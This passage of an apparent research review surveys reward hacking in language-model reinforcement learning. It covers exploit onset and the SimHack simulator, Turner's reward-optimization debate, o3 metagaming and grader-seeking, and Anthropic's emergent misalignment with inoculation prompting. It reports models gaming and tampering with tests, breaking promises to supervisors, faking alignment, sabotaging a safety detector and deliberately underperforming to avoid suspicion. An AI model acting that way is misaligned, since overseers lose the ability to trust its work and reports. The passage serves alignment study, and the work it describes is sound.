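The researchers checked for the same abilities inside the network by comparing its internal activity for high-scoring and low-scoring answers at step 200. They used the average difference as the pattern for each ability, then looked for that pattern at earlier checkpoints.

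| What the model could do | Step at which it showed in answers | Step at which it showed in internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a program solves the problem | 27 | 22 |
| Predict whether a weak test would accept it | 47 | 43 |
| Explain how it could pass without solving the problem | 103 | 96 |

Exploits reached 25% of attempts, and stayed at or above that level at the next evaluation, at about step 164.

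The graders also read the reasoning the model wrote while solving problems in training, which revealed less than the direct questions did. About a third of the exploit mechanisms the model could explain when asked were missing from that reasoning.

The order in the table is suggestive, but the wording of the questions implied that the tests might be weak. One was whether "a limited proxy evaluator" would accept the program, and another was how, concretely, the program could pass despite failing the task. The grading rules for the first ability rewarded a clear, specific judgement even if it was wrong. So the steps in the table show when the model became good at discussing weak tests on request, which may not be when it started to look for them.

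The model also used exploits before it could explain them well. In one example from step 40, it submitted an exploit and described it as a correct solution. By step 140, it wrote that the same trick did not solve the problem but that the tests would accept it. Over a fixed set of exploits, the share of reasoning in which the model treated them as correct fell from 82% at step 40 to 14% at step 200, and the share in which it admitted they were wrong rose from 11% to 74%. This resembles EleutherAI's finding that early exploits look accidental and later ones deliberate. Training may have reinforced accidental exploits first, and the model's explicit understanding of them may have come partly from that reinforcement.

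By the end, though, the understanding seems to contribute to the behaviour. Removing all three patterns from the network's activity cut the exploit rate by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary coding problems only fell from 61% to 59%. It also made the model write fewer partly correct programs that passed the weak tests, and more programs that failed them.

### Whether early scores forecast later exploits

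The researchers combined the three abilities into one score, the share of exploits in the fixed set for which the model's answers earned at least 4 out of 5 on every question. This score passed 0.35 around step 124, about 40 steps before exploits became common. This lead is weak evidence on its own, because almost anything that rises during training will cross some threshold before step 164.

A better test is whether the score adds anything to the current exploit rate. The researchers grouped 200 checkpoints from before the takeover by both measures and recorded the exploit rate 20 steps later:

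| Current exploit rate | Low score | Medium score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5–15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

A model that almost never used exploits but had a high score was therefore closer to exploits taking over than one that already used them in 15–30% of attempts but had a low score. The score could be a useful warning within a run like this one. However, the comparison doesn't control for training step. High-scoring checkpoints tend to come later in training, so the step number might predict exploits nearly as well.

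The score is less useful for comparing models. Llama-3.1-8B ended training with a score of 0.82 and used exploits in 48% of attempts, whereas the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had a slightly lower score, 0.78, but used exploits in 65%. A Llama model of the same version and size had resisted the exploit in Countdown-Code, so that resistance doesn't seem to be a general trait.

At step 180, when 40% of attempts were exploits, the researchers copied the model and trained the copy with a reward based on the complete test suite. Exploits fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the score hardly changed. After 80 steps, the researchers restored the flawed reward. Exploits returned to 25% within 22 steps, whereas reaching that level had taken 164 steps the first time, although the reward and its optimum were the same in both cases.

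The model may have remembered how the exploits worked, or exploits may have started as a larger share of its attempts. The formulas for a learner with two options give a rough idea of whether a larger starting share would be enough. Under the plain gradient, the same pressure would produce both delays if the original model had used exploits in about 0.4% of attempts, which is plausible. Under the natural gradient, the original share would have to be about one in 150 million, too rare to come up in training. The study doesn't report a precise exploit rate for the untrained model, so the second explanation remains open.

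Other copies continued training after the researchers had fixed two of the three weaknesses. Exploits then concentrated on the remaining one, and the model's ability to explain it rose 12 to 17 steps before the model's use of it did. Fixing all three weaknesses or switching to the complete tests suppressed exploits, but the score stayed above 0.7 in both cases. When the reward was a random number, the score fell back towards its early level of about 0.15.

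### Exploits that fail before they succeed

An exploit rate can also fall early in training and then rise again. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained Phi-4-mini (about four billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B (about three billion) on medium and hard programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could alter the tests, but nothing in the prompt suggested it.

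During roughly the first ten steps, many attempts replaced the tests, but mostly with new ones that the model's own program failed. These attempts earned little reward, and from about step 10 to step 25 the models tried to solve the problems honestly, but rarely succeeded because the problems were hard. They then went back to replacing the tests, this time with code that couldn't fail. This happened in all five repetitions with each model.

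After 200 steps, Phi-4-mini used the exploit on 99.9% of test problems and Llama on 78.9%. Without access to the tests, they solved 1.2% and 1.9% of the problems, while copies trained without access solved 15.2% and 6.8%.

A single count of "attempts to change the tests" combined two behaviours that training was pushing in opposite directions. Over the first 20 steps, training reduced the version of the exploit that failed, because it earned less than a correct solution, so the exploit as a whole could have seemed to be disappearing. Wu and Tang suggest that the period of honest attempts taught the models what a passing program looks like and so made the later exploits more effective, but they don't test this. The successful version may also have been present from the start at a very low frequency, with its growth hidden while the more common, failing version declined.

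Wu and Tang tested whether a shortage of honest reward brings the exploit back. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to the exploit, while Llama solved fewer and did return. In another experiment, Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions, out of 256 attempts per step, could influence each update, and they lowered that limit in stages from 50 to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner exploits took over in both models, even though an exploit still earned the same reward.

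As the calculations for GRPO suggested, the same flawed test can be much more dangerous with problems that the model can't yet solve.

An exploit can take over without scoring higher than the intended behaviour. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of simple grid games. One was a boat race in which certain tiles gave points. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to go back and forth over a single tile, which earned about 22 points. A much larger model that hadn't been trained on the game completed laps and earned about 24. The trained models found the loop almost immediately, and training reinforced it before they tried a full lap. The exploit was easy to find and the better policy was rare, the reverse of the usual worry about optimization.

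### Simulating a training run

PRIME's scores and Wu and Tang's three phases come from watching runs already under way. Deng and colleagues tried to predict before a run begins when exploits will take over. In October 2026 they presented SimHack, a simulator based on 325 training runs with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The runs cover 33 training recipes, which differ in the starting model, the choice and order of problems, the learning rate, the number of attempts per problem and the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

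The reward was the same in every recipe apart from the planted loophole. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing either the full tests or a weaker check. In 31 recipes, the weaker check was a test the model could supply itself, and in the other two it was the few examples printed in the problem. An optimal policy could therefore solve every problem, use an exploit on every problem, or mix the two.

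Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step at which at least half of attempts are exploits. In runs with the loophole that let models supply their own test, they also counted as exploits correct programs with a weak test and some failed attempts to cheat. Onset in those runs therefore marks when tampering became common, possibly before it began to do serious damage.

An exploit's initial frequency did not alone determine when it took over. In Prime Intellect's experiment with planted words, rarer words generally took over later, but Deng and colleagues found that some starting models with higher exploit rates took considerably longer to reach onset. With the same starting model, changing the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of attempts shifted the onset a great deal. Onset also varied between runs of the same recipe, because each run draws different attempts.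 Deng and colleagues therefore predict a range of onset times for each recipe instead of a single step.

SimHack doesn't model the network's parameters. For each problem, it tracks only the probabilities that the next attempt will be correct, an exploit or something else. A simulated run works as follows:

1. To set the initial probabilities, the researchers sample the untrained model many times on every problem (1,024 times in most recipes).
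2. The simulator takes the problems that the recipe schedules for the next step and randomly draws, say, 16 attempts at each from the current probabilities.
3. It scores each attempt relative to the others at the same problem, as GRPO does.
4. It uses the results to shift the probabilities for every problem, including those that weren't in this step.
5. It returns to the second stage and continues until the run ends.

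The attempts are random, so each simulated run is different. Deng and colleagues simulate every recipe 100 times to get a distribution of onset times.

The fourth stage contains what the simulator has learned from real runs. It works with log-odds, measured against the "something else" category. Let Δ be the amount by which the log-odds of an exploit on one problem have risen since the start. Leaving out a term that smooths successive updates, the new value is

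Δ′ = (1 + ηA)Δ + ηb

where η depends on the learning rate, and A and b depend on the attempts just drawn. The term with b pushes the log-odds up or down directly, while A strengthens or weakens the shift that has already built up.

SimHack calculates A and b from two short lists of numbers for each problem. One list describes how strongly a correct solution or an exploit on that problem affects other problems, and the other describes how strongly the problem responds to them. Deng and colleagues fit these numbers to a few real training runs so that the simulated probabilities match the recorded attempts as closely as possible.

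An example with invented numbers illustrates how this lets an exploit spread. Suppose the untrained model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, uses an exploit in 1% and fails in the other 89%. Rewarded exploits on other problems have since raised the log-odds of an exploit here, relative to failing, by 3, and the log-odds of a correct solution have risen by 0.5. The model would now use an exploit in 16% of attempts and solve the problem in 13%, even if this problem had never appeared in training. If ηA is 0.02 and ηb is 0.1, the next update raises the exploit's shift from 3 to 3.16, and the model uses an exploit in about 18% of attempts.

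A rare exploit may have come to dominate the runs with printed examples because it spread from one problem to others. At first, most of the programs that passed only the examples were ordinary wrong solutions. Programs that had memorized the expected answers were much rarer but eventually took over, so a developer who watched only the most common way of passing the examples would have missed them. A wrong solution passes the examples only by luck, whereas memorizing works on nearly every problem, so a model that succeeds by memorizing on one problem will probably succeed by doing it again on the next. This explanation is a guess, but Deng and colleagues found that the problems with the strongest estimated influence on exploits elsewhere were ones where the model used crude shortcuts or memorized answers.

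### How accurate the predictions were

For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same recipe. They then used it to predict the onset for eight recipes with the 4-billion-parameter model. They had trained that model ten times with each recipe but excluded those runs from the fitting.

For comparison, they used five of the real runs to predict the median onset of the other five, and repeated this for 100 random splits. The table gives the average error as a share of the real median.

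| Recipe | Error of the simulator | Error of five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random order 1 | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order 2 | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Problems with most exploits first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Problems with most exploits last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 attempts per problem | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 attempts per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
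| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

If the real median onset were step 200, an error of 11.3% would put the prediction off by about 23 steps. The simulator also ranked the recipes better than the five real runs did. The rank correlation between predicted and real onsets was 0.85 for the simulator and 0.67 for the five runs, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

The two zeros probably mean that no run with the lower learning rate reached onset, because Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset when a run never reaches it. If so, a learning rate less than half as high was enough to keep exploits from taking over during training. Predicting this correctly is a success for the simulator, but it also makes both averages look better, which would be 12.9% and 26.9% without that row.

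The simulator can predict real training runs better than five other real runs can because it has 100 trials per recipe. The five real runs and the five they predict share a recipe, so all of their error comes from chance. Two such groups still differed by nearly a quarter on average, so a developer can learn little from a handful of runs. The simulator was hardly better than the real runs at estimating the step by which the earliest fifth of runs had reached onset (a normalized loss of 7.9% against 8.3%), and a cautious developer might care more about those early cases than about the median.

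The simulator also saves compute. The ten runs it learned from took about 133 hours of processor time on Nvidia A100 chips. A single run of the larger model takes about 49 hours, so five real runs of each of the eight recipes would take nearly 2,000.

All eight recipes used the same reward function and planted loophole, so the optimum can't explain why their timing differed. The differences were still fairly predictable from how the attempts in one step change the attempts in the next. This supports the incentive view more strongly than a correct guess about direction would, because following the pressure step by step also let Deng and colleagues estimate roughly when exploits would take over. The unpredictability view still holds for any single run, where onset can come well before or after the median.

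### Delaying onset by reordering the problems

Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to look for safer ways to order the training problems. They designed a number of orders by hand, picked four that did well in simulation and trained real models on them. On average, onset came 96.6% later than with four ordinary orders, so the models could train for almost twice as long before exploits took over. Before onset, their rate of correct solutions without exploits was also 4.7% higher in relative terms. Across all eight orders, the rank correlation between simulated and real onset was 0.79.

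It is less clear how much of the delay is due to the simulator. Deng and colleagues designed these orders to delay exploits, and they describe no real runs for the designs that did badly in simulation. Such runs would show whether the simulator identified the best designs or whether most of them would have worked.

Putting the easiest problems first, one of the ordinary orders, is common because it can help models learn. In these experiments, exploits set in earlier with this order than with many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest this happens because the hard problems come late in training, when few correct solutions compete with exploits. Wu and Tang's experiments support this explanation, since exploits returned sooner when fewer correct solutions could influence the updates.

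A later onset gives developers more useful training only if they stop before the exploit takes over or repair the test, because the exploit still earns reward. They also have to be able to recognize the exploit. Deng and colleagues planted both of the loopholes themselves and wrote rules to detect their use, but an unanticipated exploit would fall into the simulator's "correct" or "something else" category. If a known exploit never appears when the researchers sample the untrained model, they still give it a small positive probability, so the predicted timing for very rare exploits depends partly on that assumption.

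The simulator also needs real runs on the same set of problems, and the timings are unlikely to carry over to another set. Larger Qwen3 models learned exploits slowly on EleutherAI's more varied problems, whereas Deng and colleagues' two Qwen3 models, which had only one loophole to learn at a time, often reached onset in runs that averaged about 230 steps. Neither Deng and colleagues nor Wu and Tang trained a model with more than eight billion parameters, and PRIME's detailed results stop at 14 billion. No one has yet tested whether a simulator fitted to small models could predict onset in a frontier system with loopholes that nobody planted.

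## Whether reinforcement learning teaches models to seek reward

By the end of training, the coding model in PRIME could usually recognize that an exploit was not a real solution, but it kept using exploits. It may have acquired a habit of writing programs that pass weak tests without solving the problem, or it may have learned to work out what its grader, the automatic process that scores its answers, would reward. Either would earn the same reward on the training problems. But a habit of tricking tests does little harm where there are no tests, while a model that looks for whatever a grader rewards could misbehave in new ways in each new setting.

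### Reward as a source of habits

In a 2022 essay, Turner argued that researchers were wrong to assume that reinforcement learning produces systems that want reward. He limited the argument to methods like PPO. He now recommends the essay to readers of his 2019 paper on power-seeking.

Suppose a person trains a robot to tidy up by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot's network was computing at the time, such as recognizing rubbish and reaching for it. Those computations are about rubbish, not the button. If the robot later discovers that the button changes its network, it still has no reason to press the button, because doing so would only make it more likely to press again, and less rubbish would end up in the bin.

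Turner calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing its task to finishing the task without getting reward. A robot that pressed its own reward button instead of clearing rubbish would qualify. He thought capable trained systems would probably care about reward a little, but he did not expect it to be their main motive.

Turner disputed the common argument that training must produce reward optimizers because it selects for high reward. He argued that natural selection favoured passing on genes, yet humans don't make that their main goal. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies it, like reaching the end of the level in CoinRun.

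Some learning algorithms provably reach the optimal policy. One of them, value iteration, keeps a table of how good each situation is and repeatedly passes value back from rewarding situations to the ones that lead to them. Turner gives the example of an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. After enough rounds of value iteration, the agent would cross the world to take the drug.

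The proof works because the algorithm takes every situation into account. A real agent learns only from what it tries, and one that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a real agent to find the drug, or a robot to come to value its button.

Turner rejects predictions based on how an optimal system would behave, but accepts that reward shapes a system at every stage of training. He advises researchers to stop looking for objectives that would be safe to maximize and instead ask which computations a given reward would strengthen.

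### Why training might favour reward-seeking anyway

One commenter agreed that training won't find optimal policies but doubted that it would fail in this particular way. The commenter argued that a system that understands the world well will earn more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to do the task. It doesn't have to stumble on a reward button first, because ordinary reward signals are imperfect and the two strategies already lead to different actions. The commenter added that GPT-3 learned to use the meanings of words, although it can't have started out doing so, and asked why training couldn't create thoughts about reward in the same way.

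Turner answered that GPT-3 learned from exact targets, whereas what a reinforcement learner learns depends on what it tries. An agent that earns reward for leaving a maze has to tell exits from walls, so training will build up that ability. The agent doesn't have to represent where the reward is stored in the computer's memory.

As the commenter says and the coding experiments show, training often rewards a model for scoring well without finishing the task. But a model can also earn that extra reward through a habit that fools one particular checker, without seeking reward in general. The argument that training teaches reward-seeking is stronger when a model faces many different graders, since no single trick would work on all of them.

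Turner also suggested that a capable agent might protect its existing goals. Suppose training has rewarded an agent with one point for each raspberry, and it now learns of a blueberry worth 100. It might foresee that eating the blueberry would turn it into a blueberry-seeker, and stay away because it still wants raspberries. Training would then never reinforce eating the blueberry. Another commenter objected that an agent able to predict its own updates could also predict the larger reward, and would pursue it. That follows if the agent chooses by predicted reward, but the dispute is about whether trained systems do.

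A third commenter described a case in which a simple training algorithm does produce a system that tracks reward. A network repeatedly chooses between two levers, only one of which pays. If the left lever pays at first, a network without memory learns to pull it and keeps pulling it after the experimenter swaps the payoffs. A network that can see its past rewards and has been trained through many such swaps pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times, then switches. It can switch without further training because it has learned a procedure for finding out which lever pays.

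The example shows that Turner's conclusion can't follow from the training algorithm alone. But the example depends on an environment in which the rewarded option keeps changing, because otherwise a fixed habit would do equally well. Large language model training may be such an environment, since it includes many tasks with different graders.

### What Turner withdrew and what he kept

In a follow-up, Turner withdrew one of his arguments. He had reasoned that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system thought about reward early in reinforcement learning, when it wouldn't yet have a concept of it. But language models are pretrained on text about reward and about AI systems that pursue it, so they can think about reward from the start of reinforcement learning, and training can strengthen those thoughts.

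He now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022. A model might imitate the stereotype of a clever AI that always seeks reward, and he thinks developers could easily create a reward optimizer on purpose. But he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce one spontaneously.

Turner did not accept that reward hacking had proved him wrong, because he thinks the term covers two different things. One is specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to pass a check, such as writing the expected answers into its program. The other is reward optimization, as when a model overwrites its reward function with the largest possible number. Turner's claim was about reward optimization, and he thinks nearly all the observed cases are specification gaming.

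As evidence, he cites a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic gradually led its model Claude towards altering its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This suggests that the model had little tendency to tamper. The result is weaker evidence about what would happen if further training rewarded tampering, because a rate of about one in 4,000 isn't far below that of the rarest words that spread in Prime Intellect's experiments.

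Turner also warns against reading too much into a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X". It might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating a way of talking from its training text, or pursuing reward for the sake of something else. To make his view testable, he listed what would prove his main prediction wrong. Someone would have to publish a credible result about a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets all of these conditions:

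- Given a clear choice, it picks more reward without a finished task over a finished task without more reward, in over 70% of cases and across varied tasks.
- It acquired this tendency from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or examples of doing so.
- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by altering the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

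### Reasoning about graders in o3

OpenAI has found that thoughts about reward become more common during training, at least in what models write. In March 2026, it reported on a period of reinforcement learning meant to improve the capabilities of o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, before any safety training. OpenAI looked for what it calls metagaming, which is reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario described in the prompt. For example, a model might consider whether hidden tests will check its work.

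Metagaming increased in tests of both alignment and engineering ability. On the alignment tests, the share of samples with an explicit remark that the situation looked like an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though this stretch of training included no alignment tasks. Longer reasoning can't fully explain the trend, because metagaming also rose in a test where the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

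Incentives also mattered. In one test, the prompt included a warning that scoring above a threshold would block the model's deployment. Remarks about being evaluated became more frequent over training with this warning, but not when a low score would block deployment.

More reasoning about oversight didn't directly lead to worse behaviour. In a test where the model could give a safety board false copies of its survey answers, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but did not change significantly overall. OpenAI also observed very little successful reward hacking in the training environments during this period. In the coding experiments, exploits became dominant first, but metagaming can evidently become common without that happening.

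These findings do not resolve Turner's ambiguity, because a model can reason about its grader and then ignore it, or respond to the grader without mentioning it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a monitor of the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

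### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Watching a model in training can't reveal its motive if several motives lead to the same behaviour. Suppose the developers want readable code and the grader rewards it. A model that cares about the developers' wishes will write readable code, and so will one that cares only about the grader. A third might satisfy the grader to avoid being changed by training. All three earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour any of them over the others.

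In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to separate such motives by changing what a model believes. The paper is a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's beliefs about the grader's preferences affect what it does. This includes models that value the grader's approval for its own sake and models that seek it as a means to another goal.

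The researchers chose coding style questions with no right answer, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. They generated thousands of documents, including news articles, memos and style guides, set in a fictional world where the grader rewards double quotes and OpenAI's leadership wants single quotes. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents describe what each party wants but never how AI models respond, so they give the model no behaviour to imitate.

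Both copies then solved ordinary coding tasks. If R is the share of answers with double quotes, the measure is

gap = R(grader wants double, leadership wants single) − R(grader wants single, leadership wants double).

If the first copy uses double quotes in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of about zero, and one that followed the leadership would have a negative gap.

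For many comparisons, the researchers subtract log-odds instead of percentages, because a rate near 0% or 100% can move only slightly further toward that limit. On the log-odds scale, the gap in the example is ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.3/0.7), or about 2.2. A rise from 1% to 2% is 0.70 on this scale, while a rise from 50% to 51% is only 0.04.

The documents must describe two parties with opposing preferences because models infer one party's preferences from another's. In early trials, the documents described only one party's wishes. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns only that the grader likes double quotes might use them because it infers that users like them too.

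### The trend over o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from the same capabilities training of o3, again before any safety training. They used all six pairings of the grader, OpenAI's leadership, users of language models and a fictional EU law. Testing each pairing with three style features and both directions of belief required 36 trained copies of each checkpoint. They averaged the results over 14 coding tests.

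The grader's advantage over each of the other parties grew between the earliest and the latest checkpoint. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to authority in general.

The results varied considerably between tests. The rise was clear in short Python tasks but uncertain in longer programming exercises. In a test that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the grader's advantage over users probably shrank. The researchers calculate a probability of almost exactly 1 that the average grader gaps increased, but this accounts only for chance variation from sampling a limited number of answers. They studied only one training run, so the probability doesn't account for how results might differ in another.

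They also considered whether the later checkpoints were simply better at using the documents. When asked directly, all the checkpoints recalled the grader's preferences almost perfectly. While solving problems, the later ones mentioned the documents more often, nearly always to recall the grader's preferences. The trend remained when the researchers counted only answers whose reasoning recalled those preferences correctly. However, in the ten tests they had added to their original four, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's answers.

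Part of the trend may therefore reflect how readily the model thinks of the grader, rather than how much weight it gives the grader when it does. This distinction would matter for Turner's question about what the model values, but it may matter little to a developer, since a model that thinks of its grader more often will also act on the grader's preferences more often.

### When the grader rewards dishonesty

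Quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment, testing honesty instead. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

The model then has to complete a coding task with a restricted editing tool. To get the necessary permission, it must promise a supervisor that it will never use the tool. It can keep its word or finish the job, but not both. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

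| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap was also small early and large late in a second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of these documents. Training it on documents that describe a grader rewarding finishing therefore changed its behavior little, but it mostly kept its promise when the documents said the grader rewards honesty. Perhaps long training on tasks with automatic checks had already taught it to act as if finishing was what the grader rewarded.

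The model's written reasoning sometimes made the choice explicit. In one example, which the researchers picked for its clarity, the model wrote that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, but that the grader runs tests, which an honest refusal would fail. It then wrote that it would make the promise and break it.

### How far to trust the measurement

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly identified the favoured party every time. On three other tests, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers say this happened because its training had to overcome the original model's preference for the grader. That is plausible, since the gaps did move towards users, but the results show that a raw gap can misidentify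 the party a model favours most.

A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained by reinforcement learning on coding problems until they learned to tamper with the tests. The table gives the average gap in the grader's favour for one style feature on short Python tasks, before and after that training:

| Model | Original | Trained to exploit tests |
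|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Kimi K2.5 is an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Redwood separately had the impression that training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly, which is consistent with the larger change.

The documents never mention tampering with tests, which has nothing to do with quotation marks. Training on one kind of exploit had therefore made the models more responsive to a grader's preferences in general, which is hard to explain if they had learned only a narrow trick. Turner was right to distinguish specification gaming from reward-seeking, but this result suggests that the two can increase together.

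The experiment gave a different result for o3 when the researchers stated the conflicting preferences in the prompt instead of training the model on documents. The early and late checkpoints both favored the grader, but the grader's advantage didn't grow consistently. When the preferences appeared in the user's message, the grader's advantage over the leadership was 50 points early and 48 late, while its advantage over users rose from 56 to 69. When they appeared in the higher-priority instructions, both advantages were larger at the early checkpoint.

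Højmark and colleagues think the late checkpoint more often treated the prompt as a possible test, which made its behaviour harder to interpret. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, seemed to do the same. It sometimes treated a stated conflict as a trap and chose against the grader. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would shrink its gaps whatever its motives.

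Both explanations are reasonable, but the researchers also favour the document method because it produces the increase they expected. That preference can't count as independent support for the increase. The results from Redwood's models are better evidence that the method works, because the researchers had good reason to expect a difference there and hadn't trained the models themselves.

### Turner's conditions and the new evidence

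The study's honesty test comes closest to meeting Turner's first condition. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise in 91% of cases, even though this meant giving up the task. When it believed that the grader had the opposite preference, it usually finished the task. It apparently followed the expected reward in both directions, at a rate well above 70%.

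However, Turner asked for varied tasks and a clear choice between reward and a finished task. Here the choice also involved a promise, which the model may have had other reasons to keep. In the style experiments, the model doesn't have to choose between reward and a finished task, because it can finish the task with either kind of quotation mark.

The study largely meets the second condition. The o3 checkpoints came from ordinary reinforcement learning, and the later training on documents included neither instructions to maximize reward nor examples of models doing so. But the document training created new models, and Højmark and colleagues did not broadly check whether it had changed them in other ways.

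Nothing in these experiments meets the third condition. Breaking a promise to a supervisor deceives the supervisor, but it doesn't alter the reward function or deceive the grader. Some o3 checkpoints searched for grading files and read them, but didn't change them. A closer case comes from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos, which Højmark and colleagues cite. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. That was an attempt to mislead whoever checked the score, but a single episode can't establish a reliable tendency.

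Turner's prediction therefore stands, although it concerns a more extreme system than the kind developers have to worry about first. The late o3 checkpoint hadn't seized control of its reward, but its behaviour still depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. The experiments can't show whether it valued reward for its own sake.

Højmark and colleagues' experiments do not show how much of the tendency to seek reward comes from reinforcement learning alone. Turner made a stricter prediction, which could be proven wrong if a reward optimizer emerged from a model that had never read about AI, or if the tendency survived the removal of stereotypes about badly behaved AI systems. Every model that Højmark and colleagues tested had learned from human writing before reinforcement learning began, so the training could strengthen an idea of a grader that the model already had.

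## Harmful behaviour that the reward never paid for

Language models also learn from human writing what sort of character cheats. A model rewarded for cheating on tests may pick up that character's other traits, including ones that earn no reward.

The first clear cases came from fine-tuning on worked examples. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model in 2025 to write insecure code. The model then advised a bored user to try random expired medicines and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general misbehaviour emergent misalignment. The effects of harmless training can spread in a similar way. A model trained to use nineteenth-century names for birds also began to assert that a woman's proper place is in the home.

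### Cheating on tests at Anthropic

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether the same thing happens when a model learns to cheat through reinforcement learning. They used coding environments from the company's own training. According to Golechha and colleagues, who later reproduced the study, these environments had three weaknesses. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, so it always matched the right answer. It could exit with a success code before the tests ran. Or it could alter the testing software so that it always reported a pass.

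According to Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover such exploits without help. MacDiarmid and colleagues therefore told the model about them, either in the prompt or by first training it on synthetic documents describing them.

As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to the tests. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that it considered harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to be aligned. When someone asked about its goals, it reasoned privately that it wanted to hack Anthropic's servers but should say it wanted to help people. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting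 misalignment. Later training on human feedback made it behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned in programming tasks.

None of this behaviour earned any reward in the coding environments. Golechha and colleagues note that in Anthropic's study, reading documents about the exploits didn't by itself raise the model's overall misalignment score. The score rose after reinforcement learning had taught the model to use the exploits.

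Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found the same timing in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and described the available exploits in the prompt. Misalignment rose as exploits became common, but not in runs that never learned to exploit the tests.

### Permission to cheat

One proposed mechanism is that training changes the model's general picture of itself. Golechha and colleagues describe this as a step from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". If that is right, a developer could reduce the spread from cheating to other harmful behaviour by changing what cheating implies about the model, even while still rewarding the cheating.

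Anthropic tested this with inoculation prompting, which Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues had tried in supervised fine-tuning in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). Their training prompts asked for the unwanted behaviour, for instance code that works only on the given test cases, and the model learned less of it. Anthropic used reinforcement learning and told the model in the prompt that exploiting the tests was acceptable. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that this reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90%. According to The Decoder, prompts that strictly warned against exploits produced far more misalignment.

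The tests gave the same reward in each case, so the difference must come from what the model learned by earning it. The absence of the training prompt doesn't seem enough to explain the difference, because a warning is also a special training prompt, and warnings made things worse. A related possibility, that the misalignment is still there but hidden, is harder to dismiss. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers, and a sentence that appeared throughout training is an obvious candidate for a trigger.

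Some calculus shows how one reward can have different side effects. Let J be the average coding reward and B the probability that the model blackmails someone in a situation outside training. A small step of size η up the gradient of J changes B by about

η ∇J · ∇B.

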